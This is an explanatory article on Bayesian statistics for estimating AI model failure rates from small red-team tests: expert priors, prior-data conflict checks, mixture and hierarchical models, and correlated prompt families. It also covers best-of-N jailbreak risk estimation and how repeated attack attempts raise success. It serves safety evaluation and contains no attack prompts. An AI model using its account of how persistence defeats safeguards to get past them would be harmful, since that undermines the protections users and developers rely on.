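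Red teams may find it harder to keep the prior separate from the trial data. The person who knows a model's safeguards best may well sit near the testers, and may have suggested some of the attacks after watching early runs. Writing down the prior before the first trial keeps the results from influencing it. If trials have already begun, the expert should list every result they have seen, and the team should leave those trials out of the count.

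### When the expert's prior is still the better choice

A default prior is not safe either, because it ignores what people know, and with 30 trials that can cause a large error.

The next table compares the two priors over repeated tests of 30 trials. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the posterior mean and the true rate, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often the 95% upper bound is above the true rate.

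| True failure rate | Typical error, expert prior | Typical error, uniform prior | Bound holds, expert prior | Bound holds, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 3.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6% | 100% |
| 5% | 3.9 | 4.7 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 5.7 | 0% | 96% |

The expert's posterior mean has a smaller typical error than the posterior mean under a uniform prior at any true failure rate below about 6%, which is 12 times what the expert expected. It also has a smaller typical error than the observed fraction of failures at true rates up to about 5%. The observed fraction is so noisy after only thirty trials that an estimate that varies less and is roughly in the right region does better, even when it is several times too low.

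The expert prior does much worse on the upper bound. If the true rate is 3%, the expert's bound is above it in only 6% of tests, because the team would have to see at least three failures for the bound to rise that far. Yet the expert's posterior mean is still closer to the truth than the uniform prior's. The typical error also weights overestimates and underestimates equally, though underestimates are usually worse for a safety decision. At this true rate, the expert's posterior mean averages 0.8% and the uniform prior's averages 5.9%.

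These results support the compromise of using the expert posterior internally and publishing the uniform-prior result next to it. An untested expert prior can't justify promising outsiders that the rate is below some limit, because the promise fails in the cases that matter.

A careful prior can also be weak. For a trial in a rare childhood disease, 15 experts agreed on Beta(3.6, 2.1) for the remission rate under the standard drug. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* reports that they agreed on it without seeing data from a related trial, and that the prior was worth about five patients. With 30 further patients, this prior would have about a sixth of the weight in the combined estimate. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* reports that the clinicians in the same trial found it especially useful to learn how many patients their opinion was worth.

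Experts also differ measurably. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel to see how much the experts' scores would vary by luck alone. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, compared with the two or three studies expected by luck. When they weighted experts by their performance on some test questions and scored the result on others, the weighted combination beat a simple average in 42 of the 49 studies, mostly because it gave narrower ranges. The simple average was slightly better calibrated, so a team worried mainly about overconfidence could reasonably prefer it.

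The right benchmark for an expert prior may be a simple rule based on past results rather than a uniform prior. In the 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute scored, individual forecasters failed to outperform two such rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but not better than the trend rule. Likewise, the booster record would have given NASA a better estimate than its managers did. Where a laboratory has comparable past results, the expert should start from them and explain any departure.

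Giving an expert prior its full strength is therefore justified when the expert has made many similar estimates, learned the answers and proved well calibrated, as the better weather forecasters had. Few people yet have such a record with the failure rates of AI models. The case is weaker still when the attack is new, the model is unlike its predecessors, or the expert's employer wants to release the model. These problems would matter little if the prior counted for five trials, but when it counts for 200, the team needs evidence that the expert is right about 95% of the time when "95% sure".

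## Test the prior and replace it where it fails

A team with no record of an expert's past estimates can still compare the prior with the trials. Any prior for the failure rate implies a probability for each possible number of failures. If the observed number had a very low probability under the prior, then the prior, the trials or the scoring needs checking.

### The prior predictive check

To get the probability of each number of failures before any trials, use the Beta-Binomial formula with the prior's parameters instead of the posterior's. Under Beta(1,199), the probability of no failures in 30 trials is 86.9%, and the probability of exactly one is 11.4%. That leaves 1.7% for two or more, so an expert who holds this prior should expect two or more failures in about one of every 60 such tests.

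Statisticians call this prior-data conflict. The FDA, the US drug regulator, defines it in draft guidance from January 2026 as data "notably inconsistent with the prior distribution". The agency wants drug companies to simulate the effects of this conflict while designing a trial.

The calculation is called a prior predictive check, and *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) traces it to the statistician George Box in 1980. In a version that Evans and Moshonov proposed in 2006, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all results no more probable than the observed one. Under Beta(1,199), these results are the observed number of failures and every higher number. The check uses only the count because the order of the results doesn't affect the posterior. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) explains that the remaining detail,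 such as which trials failed, is useful for checking the likelihood.

No threshold is correct for every test, though many people would treat anything below 5% as a warning. The 1.7% is not the probability that the expert is right. The two leaks could also come from a judge that flags harmless replies, or from a tester who reused a trick that had just worked. The team should reread both transcripts before concluding that the prior is wrong.

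A clean test can't produce a warning under Beta(1,199), because zero is the most probable count. Every possible result is therefore "no more probable than the observed one", and their probabilities sum to 100%. The same is true of any Beta(1,b) prior, so 24 shuttle flights without a loss would have produced no warning under the Beta(1,99999) prior that represented NASA's managers. A clean test conflicts only with a prior that makes failures common. For example, 30 clean trials have a probability of 0.2% under Beta(40,160), which has a mean of 20%.

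The check therefore catches an optimistic expert only if enough failures turn up, and in 30 trials they often don't.

| True failure rate | Tests with two or more failures in 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 3% | 23% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 82% |

If the true rate is 3%, six times the expert's estimate, the check misses the error in 77% of tests. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) points out that a uniform prior never fails the check. It gives every count from 0 to 30 the same probability, 1 in 31, so no count can be surprising.

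When an expert's prior fails, that paper suggests replacing it with a weaker one. If the team keeps a = 1 and lowers b, the probability of two or more failures reaches 5% at Beta(1,102), which has a mean of about 1%. If it keeps the mean at 0.5% and lowers only the strength, the probability never gets above about 3.4%, because weaker priors with that mean concentrate near zero. Reaching 5% therefore requires raising the expert's mean as well. A team that picks a new prior because of the results, then updates it with the same results, uses them twice, so it would do better to choose the fallback before the first trial.

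### Mixing two priors

An expert may think that the failure rate is almost certainly low, but that it could be anything if the safeguards have a hole. Suppose the expert gives a 90% chance to Beta(1,199) and a 10% chance to a uniform distribution, where every rate is equally likely. The expert then puts the chance that the rate is below 1.5% at 86%, and the chance that it is above 10% at 9%.

No single Beta distribution expresses this well. Beta(0.037, 1) comes close to both percentages, but it puts half its probability on rates below about seven in a billion. Its strength is also only about 1, so the expert's opinion would barely affect the estimate after 30 trials. Two failures would raise the mean to 6.6%, close to the observed 6.7%.

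A mixture prior keeps both possibilities by adding two Beta distributions with weights:

$$0.9\;\text{Beta}(1,199) + 0.1\;\text{Beta}(1,1).$$

The FDA's guidance describes such priors and interprets each weight as the "probability of applicability" of the information behind it.

To update the mixture, the team adds the counts to each part's parameters as usual. It then changes the weights according to how probable each part had made the observed count. If w is the expert's starting weight, and P_E and P_B are the probabilities of the count under the expert's prior and the broad one, the new weight is

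$$w' = \frac{w\,P_E}{w\,P_E + (1-w)\,P_B}.$$

This is Bayes' theorem applied to the question of which prior is right. Two failures in 30 have a probability of 1.46% under the expert's prior and 3.23% under the uniform one. The expert's weight therefore falls from 90% to 80%, and the posterior mean is

$$0.80 \times 1.3\% + 0.20 \times 9.4\% \approx 2.9\%.$$

| Failures in 30 | Weight on the broad part | Mean, expert alone | Mean, mixture | Upper bound, expert alone | Upper bound, mixture |
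|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.43% | 0.45% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.87% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 66% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 3.4% | 22% |
| 4 | 94% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 4.0% | 27% |

If a model leaks in four of 30 sessions, the expert's prior alone gives an estimated failure rate of 2.2%. The mixture gives 14.9%, because 94% of the weight has moved to its broad part. If no session leaks, the two priors give nearly the same estimate, so the mixture doesn't protect against an expert's excessive optimism when the trials haven't exposed it.

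With two failures, the posterior is mostly split between a rate near 1%, with 80% probability, and one near 9%, with 20%. Its mean of 2.9% is therefore easy to misread as a rate of about 3%. The upper bound better reflects the chance of a high rate because it rises from 2.7% to 12%.

### Choosing the weight and the broad part

The 10% weight is another judgement, and it affects the answer. After two failures, the mean is 2.1% if the broad part starts with a weight of 5%, 4.2% with a weight of 20%, and 6.9% with a weight of 50%.

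Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, suggest inferring the weight instead of asking for it directly. For clinical trials that borrow data from earlier ones, they propose asking doctors what result would leave them evenly split on whether the old data still apply. A red team could ask how many failures in 30 trials would leave the expert evenly split on whether the original estimate applies. An answer of three implies a starting weight of about 5% for the broad part, and two implies 31%.

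The shape of the broad part also matters. The uniform distribution raises the mean of the whole prior to about 5.5%, 11 times the rate the expert gave for the next session, and an expert might reasonably object. Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 10%, raises it only to 1.45%. But two failures in 30 are much more probable under Beta(1,9) than under the uniform distribution, so after the test the broad part has 52% of the weight instead of 20%, and the posterior mean is 4.5% instead of 2.9%.

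Making the broad part as uninformative as possible can leave too much weight on the expert's prior. If Beta(0.001, 0.001) replaces the uniform part, the starting weights stay at 90% and 10%, and four of the 30 trials fail, the expert's part ends up with 93% of the weight and the mean is only 2.9%. This happens because Beta(0.001, 0.001) puts nearly all its probability next to 0 and next to 1, which makes four failures in 30 even less likely than the expert's prior does. Ratta and colleagues prove that, with fixed starting weights, the final weight of a Beta(ε, ε) part approaches zero as ε does, unless none or all of the trials failed. They avoid this by lowering the expert's starting weight as the broad part gets weaker. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) reports the same problem for averages of continuous measurements, and finds that a broad part worth one observation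 responds faster to conflict. For 30 red-team trials, a uniform part or Beta(1, 9) is enough.

Some statisticians use the data to set the weight. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) tests a version that bases the weight of the broad part on the result of the prior predictive check. The team then avoids the difficult choice of a weight, but this again uses the trials twice, once to set the weight and once to update the prior.

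A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog also objected to mixtures in general, in reply to Egidi's guest post *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*. The post analyses two invented samples of 15 patients each. A drug seems to work in the first, but 14 of the 15 patients in the second die. An analysis of the second sample still finds a benefit if it uses the first as its prior, but finds harm if it nearly ignores the first. A mixture gives a result in between. The reader argued that ordinary updating gives the same answer whichever sample comes first, while a mixture discounts whichever is older. This objection is serious when the prior consists of real trials on the same model, because a mixture then throws away good data. It is weaker when the prior consists of an expert's 200 imaginary trials.

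### A grid of priors

A team can run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with many priors to see whether the conclusion changes, instead of building doubt into one prior. The FDA guidance calls for companies to plan this analysis in advance, using a range of reasonable alternative priors. For a Beta prior, the natural grid varies the mean and the strength. Each cell below gives the posterior mean after no failures in 30 trials, then after two failures.

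| Prior mean | Strength 20 | Strength 50 | Strength 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2%, 4.2% | 0.3%, 2.8% | 0.4%, 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.4%, 4.4% | 0.6%, 3.1% | 0.9%, 1.7% |
| 2% | 0.8%, 4.8% | 1.3%, 3.8% | 1.7%, 2.6% |

Suppose the laboratory will release the model only if the mean is below 2%. After a clean test, all nine priors lead to release. After two leaks, only two priors do, both with a strength of 200. Anyone who wants to release the model after two leaks is relying on the expert's claim to know as much as 200 trials would show.

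The grid has to include higher means as well as different strengths, because varying only the strength can be falsely reassuring. With the mean fixed at 0.5%, lowering the strength from 200 to 20 reduces the estimate after a clean test from 0.4% to 0.2% and the upper bound from 1.3% to 1.2%. The model looks safer when the expert is less confident because the weaker prior has more of its probability near zero.

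Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, treat the whole grid as the prior and report the range of answers. They argue that a single Beta prior hides a conflict with the data by averaging the two, which gives "a false sense of certainty". In the running example, the posterior has a strength of 230 whether the test is clean or finds two leaks, although the expert had considered two leaks very improbable.

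If the prior means run from m₁ to m₂ and the strengths from N₁ to N₂, the gap between the lowest and highest posterior means is

$$\frac{N_2(m_2-m_1)}{N_2+n} \;+\; d\,\frac{n\,(N_2-N_1)}{(N_1+n)(N_2+n)},$$

where d is the distance from the observed fraction of failures to the nearest prior mean in the range. The second term grows as the trials move away from what the expert expected. For the grid above, the gap is 1.5 percentage points after a clean test and 3.5 after two leaks. With the strength fixed at 200, it would be 1.3 points in both cases, so a team that varies only the mean won't see the conflict. Walter and Coolen also propose a more complicated set of priors whose range shrinks when the trials agree closely with the expert.

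Small tests are not always this sensitive to the prior. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that its estimates did not become more sensitive with only a few responses per prompt. But those responses came from every prompt in a benchmark, and an estimate for the whole benchmark can use all of them, while an estimate from thirty trials of one kind has only those thirty to use.

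### Conservative Bayesian inference

Someone still has to choose the Beta distributions in a grid. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor, have a stricter method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, for instance "I am 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1.5%". The method then searches all priors of any shape that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

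Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this for a common question: how likely is the software to get through its next m uses without a failure? Suppose the assessor divides the rates from 0 to 1 into intervals and gives interval i a probability p_i. After n clean trials, the lowest possible probability of m more clean ones is

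$$\varphi^* = \min_{\theta_i \text{ in interval } i}\;\frac{\sum_i p_i\,(1-\theta_i)^{n+m}}{\sum_i p_i\,(1-\theta_i)^{n}}.$$

They prove that the worst prior puts the whole of each p_i on a single rate, and that a critical rate θ* determines which one. It satisfies

$$\varphi^* = \frac{n+m}{n}\,(1-\theta^*)^m.$$

The worst rate in each interval is the one closest to θ*. This is the highest rate in an interval below θ*, the lowest in an interval above it, and θ* itself in the interval that contains it. Above θ*, a higher rate would have made the clean test so improbable that the rate keeps little weight.

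With the expert's single belief and 30 clean trials, the critical rate for the next trial is 4.7%. The worst prior puts 95% of its probability on exactly 1.5% and the other 5% on 4.7%. Under this prior, the chance that the next session leaks is 1.6%, compared with 0.43% under Beta(1,199). The 0.43% estimate is so low mostly because of the shape of the Beta curve below 1.5%, which the expert's 95% statement doesn't determine.

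Salako and Muhammad compare their method with a uniform prior for an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 uses will be free of failures. With the uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602 clean trials. They then keep only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior with the same three probabilities requires 46,861 clean trials, about ten times as many. If one trial fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

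If the assessor has given probabilities for only two intervals, a single failure reduces the method's worst-case chance of future success to zero, however many trials were clean. The worst-case prior puts the lower interval's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the rest on rates close to 100%. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result shows how little the assessor had justified, and they reject the complaint that it is too conservative.

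A third interval avoids the zero. Suppose the expert gives an 18% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, a 77% chance that it is between 0.1% and 1.5%, and a 5% chance that it is higher, all of which fit Beta(1,199). After two leaks in 30 sessions, the worst-case chance that the next session leaks is 17%, compared with 1.3% under the expert's full prior and 9.4% under a uniform prior. The worst prior puts the 5% probability at a rate of about 21% and the rest at rates so low that two leaks would be nearly impossible.

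### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Conservative inference reports only the worst-case estimate. Imprecise probability, the theory behind Walter and Coolen's ranges, reports both the best and worst cases, and a wide gap between them shows that the conclusion depends on unsettled beliefs.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, for a stated mix of user tasks. Its statistical model groups tasks into domains and subdomains. Results on Python tasks can inform the estimate for C++ tasks, because both are coding, but not the estimate for legal questions. Each estimate is a set of posterior distributions, one for each prior the assessor considers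 possible.

The running example shows such a range without the hierarchy. The priors from Beta(1,46) to Beta(1,199) correspond to between 50% and 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5%. Across these priors, the probability of no leak in the next 100 attack sessions is between 43% and 70% after 30 clean trials, and between 8% and 34% after two leaks in 30 trials. If someone needs at least an even chance of no leak, the model falls short under every one of these priors after two leaks, but the clean result doesn't settle the question because its range includes 50%.

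Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, and they warn that agents with memory need a different model. The method also requires an estimate of the future mix of tasks. Developers can estimate this mix for ordinary users from usage logs, but a red team would have to guess what attackers will try.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends supplementing probability with two other measures, Belief and Plausibility. Lohn's example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. The Belief in a star is one in six, because the evidence supports a star on one side. The Plausibility is four in six, because the evidence rules out two sides. Someone asked for a single probability might say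 one in three, going by the three visible sides, which would hide how much is unknown. Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it.

Those questions would improve an interview about failure rates. One expert might estimate 0.5% after studying the filters, while another might give the same figure because no one has reported a leak. The strength of a Beta prior can reflect this difference, but only if the interviewer learns what each estimate is based on.

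The arithmetic that follows is less convincing. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If they represent confidence that no catastrophe will occur, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling disagreement. Lohn acknowledges an important shortcoming, which is that there are many such rules and they sometimes give strange results. The brief is about one-off catastrophes, for which nobody can run trials, whereas a red team can run more trials and already has a standard way to learn from them with Beta priors.

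### When caution settles nothing

Worst-case answers can be too weak to use. If the team keeps only the belief that the rate is 95% likely to be below 1.5%, then after 30 clean trials the worst-case chance of no leak in the next 1,000 attack sessions is about one in four million. Under the expert's full prior, the chance is 19%. The true answer could be almost anything in between, and a laboratory could not use either number to choose between two models.

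More testing doesn't necessarily help either. With that single belief, the worst-case chance of a leak in the next session never falls below 1.5%, even after a million clean trials, because the whole 95% probability might sit at a rate of exactly 1.5%. To get a lower figure, the expert has to state and defend another belief, such as the 18% chance that the rate is below 0.1%. The method may be most useful to a red team for showing which beliefs a safety claim needs. Salako and Muhammad concede that very demanding claims will require beliefs that strongly influence the result, so a conservative assessor still depends on expert judgement.

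For a decision after 30 trials, a mixture prior written down in advance is usually more useful. It gives one answer, it responds to failures, and the team can explain its weights. The grid belongs next to it in the published results so that readers can substitute their own view of the expert. Where the priors in the grid disagree, the team can also calculate how much more evidence would resolve the disagreement. After two leaks in 30 sessions, 70 further clean sessions would lower the mean to 2% or less under all nine priors.

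## Check whether the trials are interchangeable

Those 70 further sessions would count in full only if they were interchangeable with one another and with the first 30. The first 30 must also be interchangeable with one another. The Beta rule treats them as 30 separate pieces of evidence, but if the testers wrote five scripts and used six versions of each, the sessions provide less evidence than that.

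### What de Finetti's theorem allows

De Finetti proved that if trials are exchangeable, however long the series continues, there is a distribution F over the rates from 0 to 1 such that any particular sequence of n results with k failures has the probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,dF(\theta).$$

The expression inside the integral is the probability of that sequence if the trials are independent and all have failure rate θ. The integral averages this probability over F, which serves as the prior. The rate θ is the share of failures that the trials would approach if they continued forever. A team that judges its trials exchangeable can therefore use the binomial likelihood with a single prior, without a theory of why the model fails.

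The theorem doesn't restrict the shape of F, so it gives no reason to choose a Beta distribution, let alone Beta(1,199). A team also can't use the theorem to check whether its trials are exchangeable, because that depends on how the team chose and ran them.

The condition about length matters too. Suppose a team has two scripts, knows that exactly one works, and runs them in random order. The failure is equally likely to come first or second, so the two trials are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent trials could produce this pattern, because independent trials would sometimes give two failures or none. Under de Finetti's formula, one failure can never make another less likely, as it does here. A team that works through a short list without repeats has a milder form of this problem, but with thousands of scripts the difference is negligible.

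### Prompts don't have to be equally hard

The method doesn't need every prompt to have the same chance of success, provided that the tester draws each prompt at random and tries it once. Suppose that 10% of the prompts on a long list work half the time and the rest never work. Each session then has a 5% chance of producing a model failure, whatever happened in earlier sessions. The probability of 30 clean sessions is 0.95^30, or 21%, the same as if every prompt worked 5% of the time.

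A team might instead run a fixed list of 30 scripts once each. If three of them work half the time and the others never do, the average rate is again 5%, but the chance of a clean test is only 0.5^3, or 12.5%. For any fixed list with a given average, differences between the scripts make a clean result less likely than the binomial formula predicts. The formula is therefore cautious here, but the result applies only to those 30 scripts.

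When a tester repeats or rewords a script, the second result adds less information than a fresh script would, because if the first version works, the second probably will too.

Hand-picking scripts causes a different error. A tester who recognises and picks the scripts that work will see failures in half of the sessions, and one who unknowingly picks only scripts that don't will see none. Neither result estimates the 5% average, and correcting for correlation can't fix that.

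### Families of similar prompts

Suppose that the 30 sessions come from five families of six rewordings, and that any two results within a family have a correlation of ρ. If p is the average failure rate and m the size of a family, the number of failures in one family has the variance

$$m\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent trials. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, accounts for each trial's correlation with the other m−1. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials, which is how many independent trials would estimate the average rate equally well. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the 30 sessions estimate the average rate about as well as 12 independent sessions would.

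The table compares ways of allocating 30 trials at this correlation. For the last column, the families' failure rates follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 5%.

| Families × trials in each | Design effect | Effective trials | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 1 | 1.0 | 30 | 21% |
| 15 × 2 | 1.3 | 23 | 27% |
| 5 × 6 | 2.5 | 12 | 43% |
| 1 × 30 | 9.7 | 3 | 72% |

A model that fails in one session out of 20 would thus pass the five-family test 43% of the time. More rewordings would help little, because at this correlation a single family can never count as more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent trials.

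The effective number is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean test. Putting 12 trials into the binomial formula gives 54% instead of 43%, because for this purpose the 30 sessions are equivalent to about 17 independent trials. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends the Beta-Binomial model used for the table. In both calculations, any positive correlation makes a clean result more likely at a given average rate.

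Allowing for the families raises the 95% upper credible bound after a clean test from 9.2% to 16% with a uniform prior on the average rate, but only from 1.30% to 1.38% with the expert's Beta(1,199) prior. As with an unreliable judge, a strong prior makes a flaw in the trials hard to notice because the bound barely changes.

The team also needs a value for ρ. It can't estimate one from a clean test, because a low average rate and a high correlation both make clean tests common. Failures are more informative if the team records which family each one occurred in. Two failures in 30 trials would fall in the same family 17% of the time if the trials were independent, and 70% of the time if ρ were 0.3 and the average rate were 5%.

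Even a small correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of trials when families are large. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce it to 29% of the nominal number. Kaur wants laboratories to publish the correlation, or an upper limit for it, along with an exact interval based on the actual counts and an interval from a model that allows for clustering. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none with the information on dependence needed to interpret it.

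### One unknown rate or many different rates

The expert's Beta(1,199) describes uncertainty about a single rate, so more trials would narrow it towards a spike at the true rate. The Beta distribution in the family example describes how rates vary between families. More trials would show its shape more clearly but would not narrow it, because the families differ.

The sum a+b also changes its meaning. For an expert's prior it is the prior strength. For a population of prompts it determines the correlation between two tries at the same prompt:

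$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+1}.$$

A correlation of 0.3 therefore means that a+b is 2.33, and the smaller the sum, the more the prompts differ.

The next table shows why the difference matters. In all three rows, the average failure rate is 1%.

| How the prompts differ | At least one failure in 100 tries at one random prompt | At least one failure in 100 tries, each at a new random prompt |
|---|---|---|
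| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 63% | 63% |
| Rates follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 22% | 63% |
| 1% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 1% | 63% |

You can't distinguish these models by trying each prompt once, but the difference matters to attackers. Almost anyone can succeed against the first model by repeating almost any prompt enough times. Most attackers would never succeed against the last model by repeating their prompt, but anyone who finds a bad prompt can use it every time and share it with others.

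### A separate posterior for each prompt

To learn how prompts differ, the team has to try at least some of them more than once. The simplest model gives each prompt its own Beta prior and its own count. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* takes this approach. It draws random rates from each prompt's posterior to estimate the summary the tester needs, such as the average, the worst prompt or the number of prompts above a threshold.

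A model can fail far more often on its worst prompt than it does on average. When tested on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini refused most of them more than 95% of the time. Yet there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of the requests less than 2% of the time.

A single run can also make a system look more reliable than it is. On 27 web-research questions from the GAIA benchmark, an agent answered 17 correctly in one run, but repeated runs suggested that only about 6 had a success rate above 90%. Part of the gap arises because the single run always took the model's most probable output. A question that the agent usually gets right would therefore count as a pass, even if the agent often gets it wrong under normal random sampling.

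The same method can be used to choose the next prompt, by picking the one expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. On two agent benchmarks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs to estimate how many tasks exceeded a reliability threshold than a procedure that ran every task equally often. It saved no runs on JailbreakBench at a 95% threshold, because nearly all the prompts gave similar results. Choosing prompts this way doesn't distort the estimate, because each prompt keeps its own count. In a single pooled count, uncertain prompts would get too much weight.

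Separate posteriors work badly when each prompt is tried only once. Suppose a team runs 30 different prompts once each, sees no failures, and uses a uniform prior for every prompt. Each posterior is Beta(1,2), with a mean of 33%. The average failure rate across the prompts is then also estimated at 33%, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 42%, even though no trial failed. Each uniform prior counts as one failure in two trials, so the 30 priors add 30 imaginary failures.

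### Letting prompts inform one another

Hierarchical models avoid this by treating the prompts or families as draws from a common population. In effect, the population becomes the prior for each family, and the usual Beta update gives the family's estimate.

Suppose both leaks in the 30 sessions came from the same family, and the population has a mean of 5% and an a+b of 2.33. The estimate is then 25% for that family and 1.4% for each of the other four. Statisticians call this partial pooling, a compromise between treating all 30 sessions alike, which would have hidden the weak family, and treating the families separately, which would have ignored what they have in common.

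In practice, the statistical model also has to estimate the population's mean and a+b. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework is meant to work with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. Such small samples are common because the model output for a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, according to the institute's web page on *HiBayES*.

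One of their examples uses four language models on 165 GAIA tasks, with about ten attempts per task for each model and setting. For most tasks, the attempts all succeeded or all failed. A statistical model that let success rates vary between tasks according to a Beta distribution predicted the results better than an otherwise identical binomial model. If red-team prompts behave similarly, repeating them is a poor use of a small budget. When the results of repeated tries at the same prompt have a correlation of 0.9, ten tries give as much information as 1.1 independent trials.

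Hierarchical models also change how much each group counts. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The overall estimate in Luettgau and colleagues' model lies midway between the two groups. The right weights depend on the purpose. A red team that wants to predict failures in use needs to weight each kind of script by how often attackers will try it, which it can't infer from the number of scripts its testers wrote.

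A hierarchical model needs a prior for how much the families differ. With few trials, this prior can strongly affect the result, because five families provide little evidence about the spread between them. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior on the spread between groups was so narrow that it made a gap as large as the observed one very unlikely. The thousands of answers in that example outweighed the prior, but six sessions per family would not, and the model would treat the families as nearly identical, which is the assumption the team wanted to check. A red team should therefore try several priors for the spread, just as it does for the failure rate.

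### Finding the families automatically

The team may not know which prompts belong together, especially if the prompts came from a public list. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, use a small language model to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They then group prompts with similar embeddings and assume that all the prompts in a group have the same success rate. Their method treats the number of groups as unknown and averages over possible groupings, giving more weight to those that fit the results.

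They first measured clustering in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. On a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered prompts and 1 means strong clustering, all 15 scored above 0.6. They then ran four sets of attacks on two small open models, 25 times per prompt. Treating the prompts as independent overstated their effective number by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping them reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

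The correction could change a comparison between models. In one set of attacks, the plain averages were 31% for the first model and 21% for the second. After automatic grouping, they were about 25% and 24%. With groups labelled by hand, they were 20% and 23%, which reversed the order. These estimates all use the same results, but they differ because the method gives each group equal weight, however many prompts it contains. The choice of groups therefore partly determines what the average means.

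For the first model in that comparison, automatic grouping narrowed the plain interval of 22–40% to 24–28%, although a correction for overlapping evidence would normally widen it. The interval narrowed because Llewellyn and colleagues estimate the average over the groups in the benchmark and leave out the chance that other groups would have behaved differently. That is reasonable for describing a benchmark but too optimistic for predicting kinds of attack that nobody has tried.

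Similar meaning is also an imperfect sign of similar results. Two differently worded scripts may exploit the same weakness, and a small change in wording may determine whether a script works. A red team with 30 scripts can read them all and group them by the weakness they target, which may be more useful than grouping them by wording.

### Predicting many tries from a few

Once a team knows how failure rates vary between prompts, it can estimate what a persistent attacker would achieve. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* does this with a method called SABER. It fits a Beta distribution to a limited number of tries at each harmful request, then predicts the share of requests that would fail at least once in N tries. For large N, this share is approximately

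$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The first parameter, a, determines how quickly persistence pays off. If a = 0.4, making ten times as many tries reduces the share of requests that have never failed to about 40% of its previous value. If a = 0.1, it reduces that share only to about 79%.

The most accurate version also uses the share of requests that had already failed in the n tries of the test. Writing S(n) for that share, it predicts

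$$S(N) \approx 1 - \bigl(1-S(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

The test used 159 requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and automatic judge. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed fraction of failures as its true rate, had an average error of 12 points. In one combination, where the true share was 75%, SABER predicted 74% and the simpler method predicted 63%. The simpler method is less accurate because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 tries will never fail. SABER assigns such a request a small failure rate, based on the results for the other requests.

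Single-try results can even rank attacks in the wrong order. Of two attacks on the same model, the one that succeeded less often on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Its successes were spread over more of the requests, so repeated tries helped it more.

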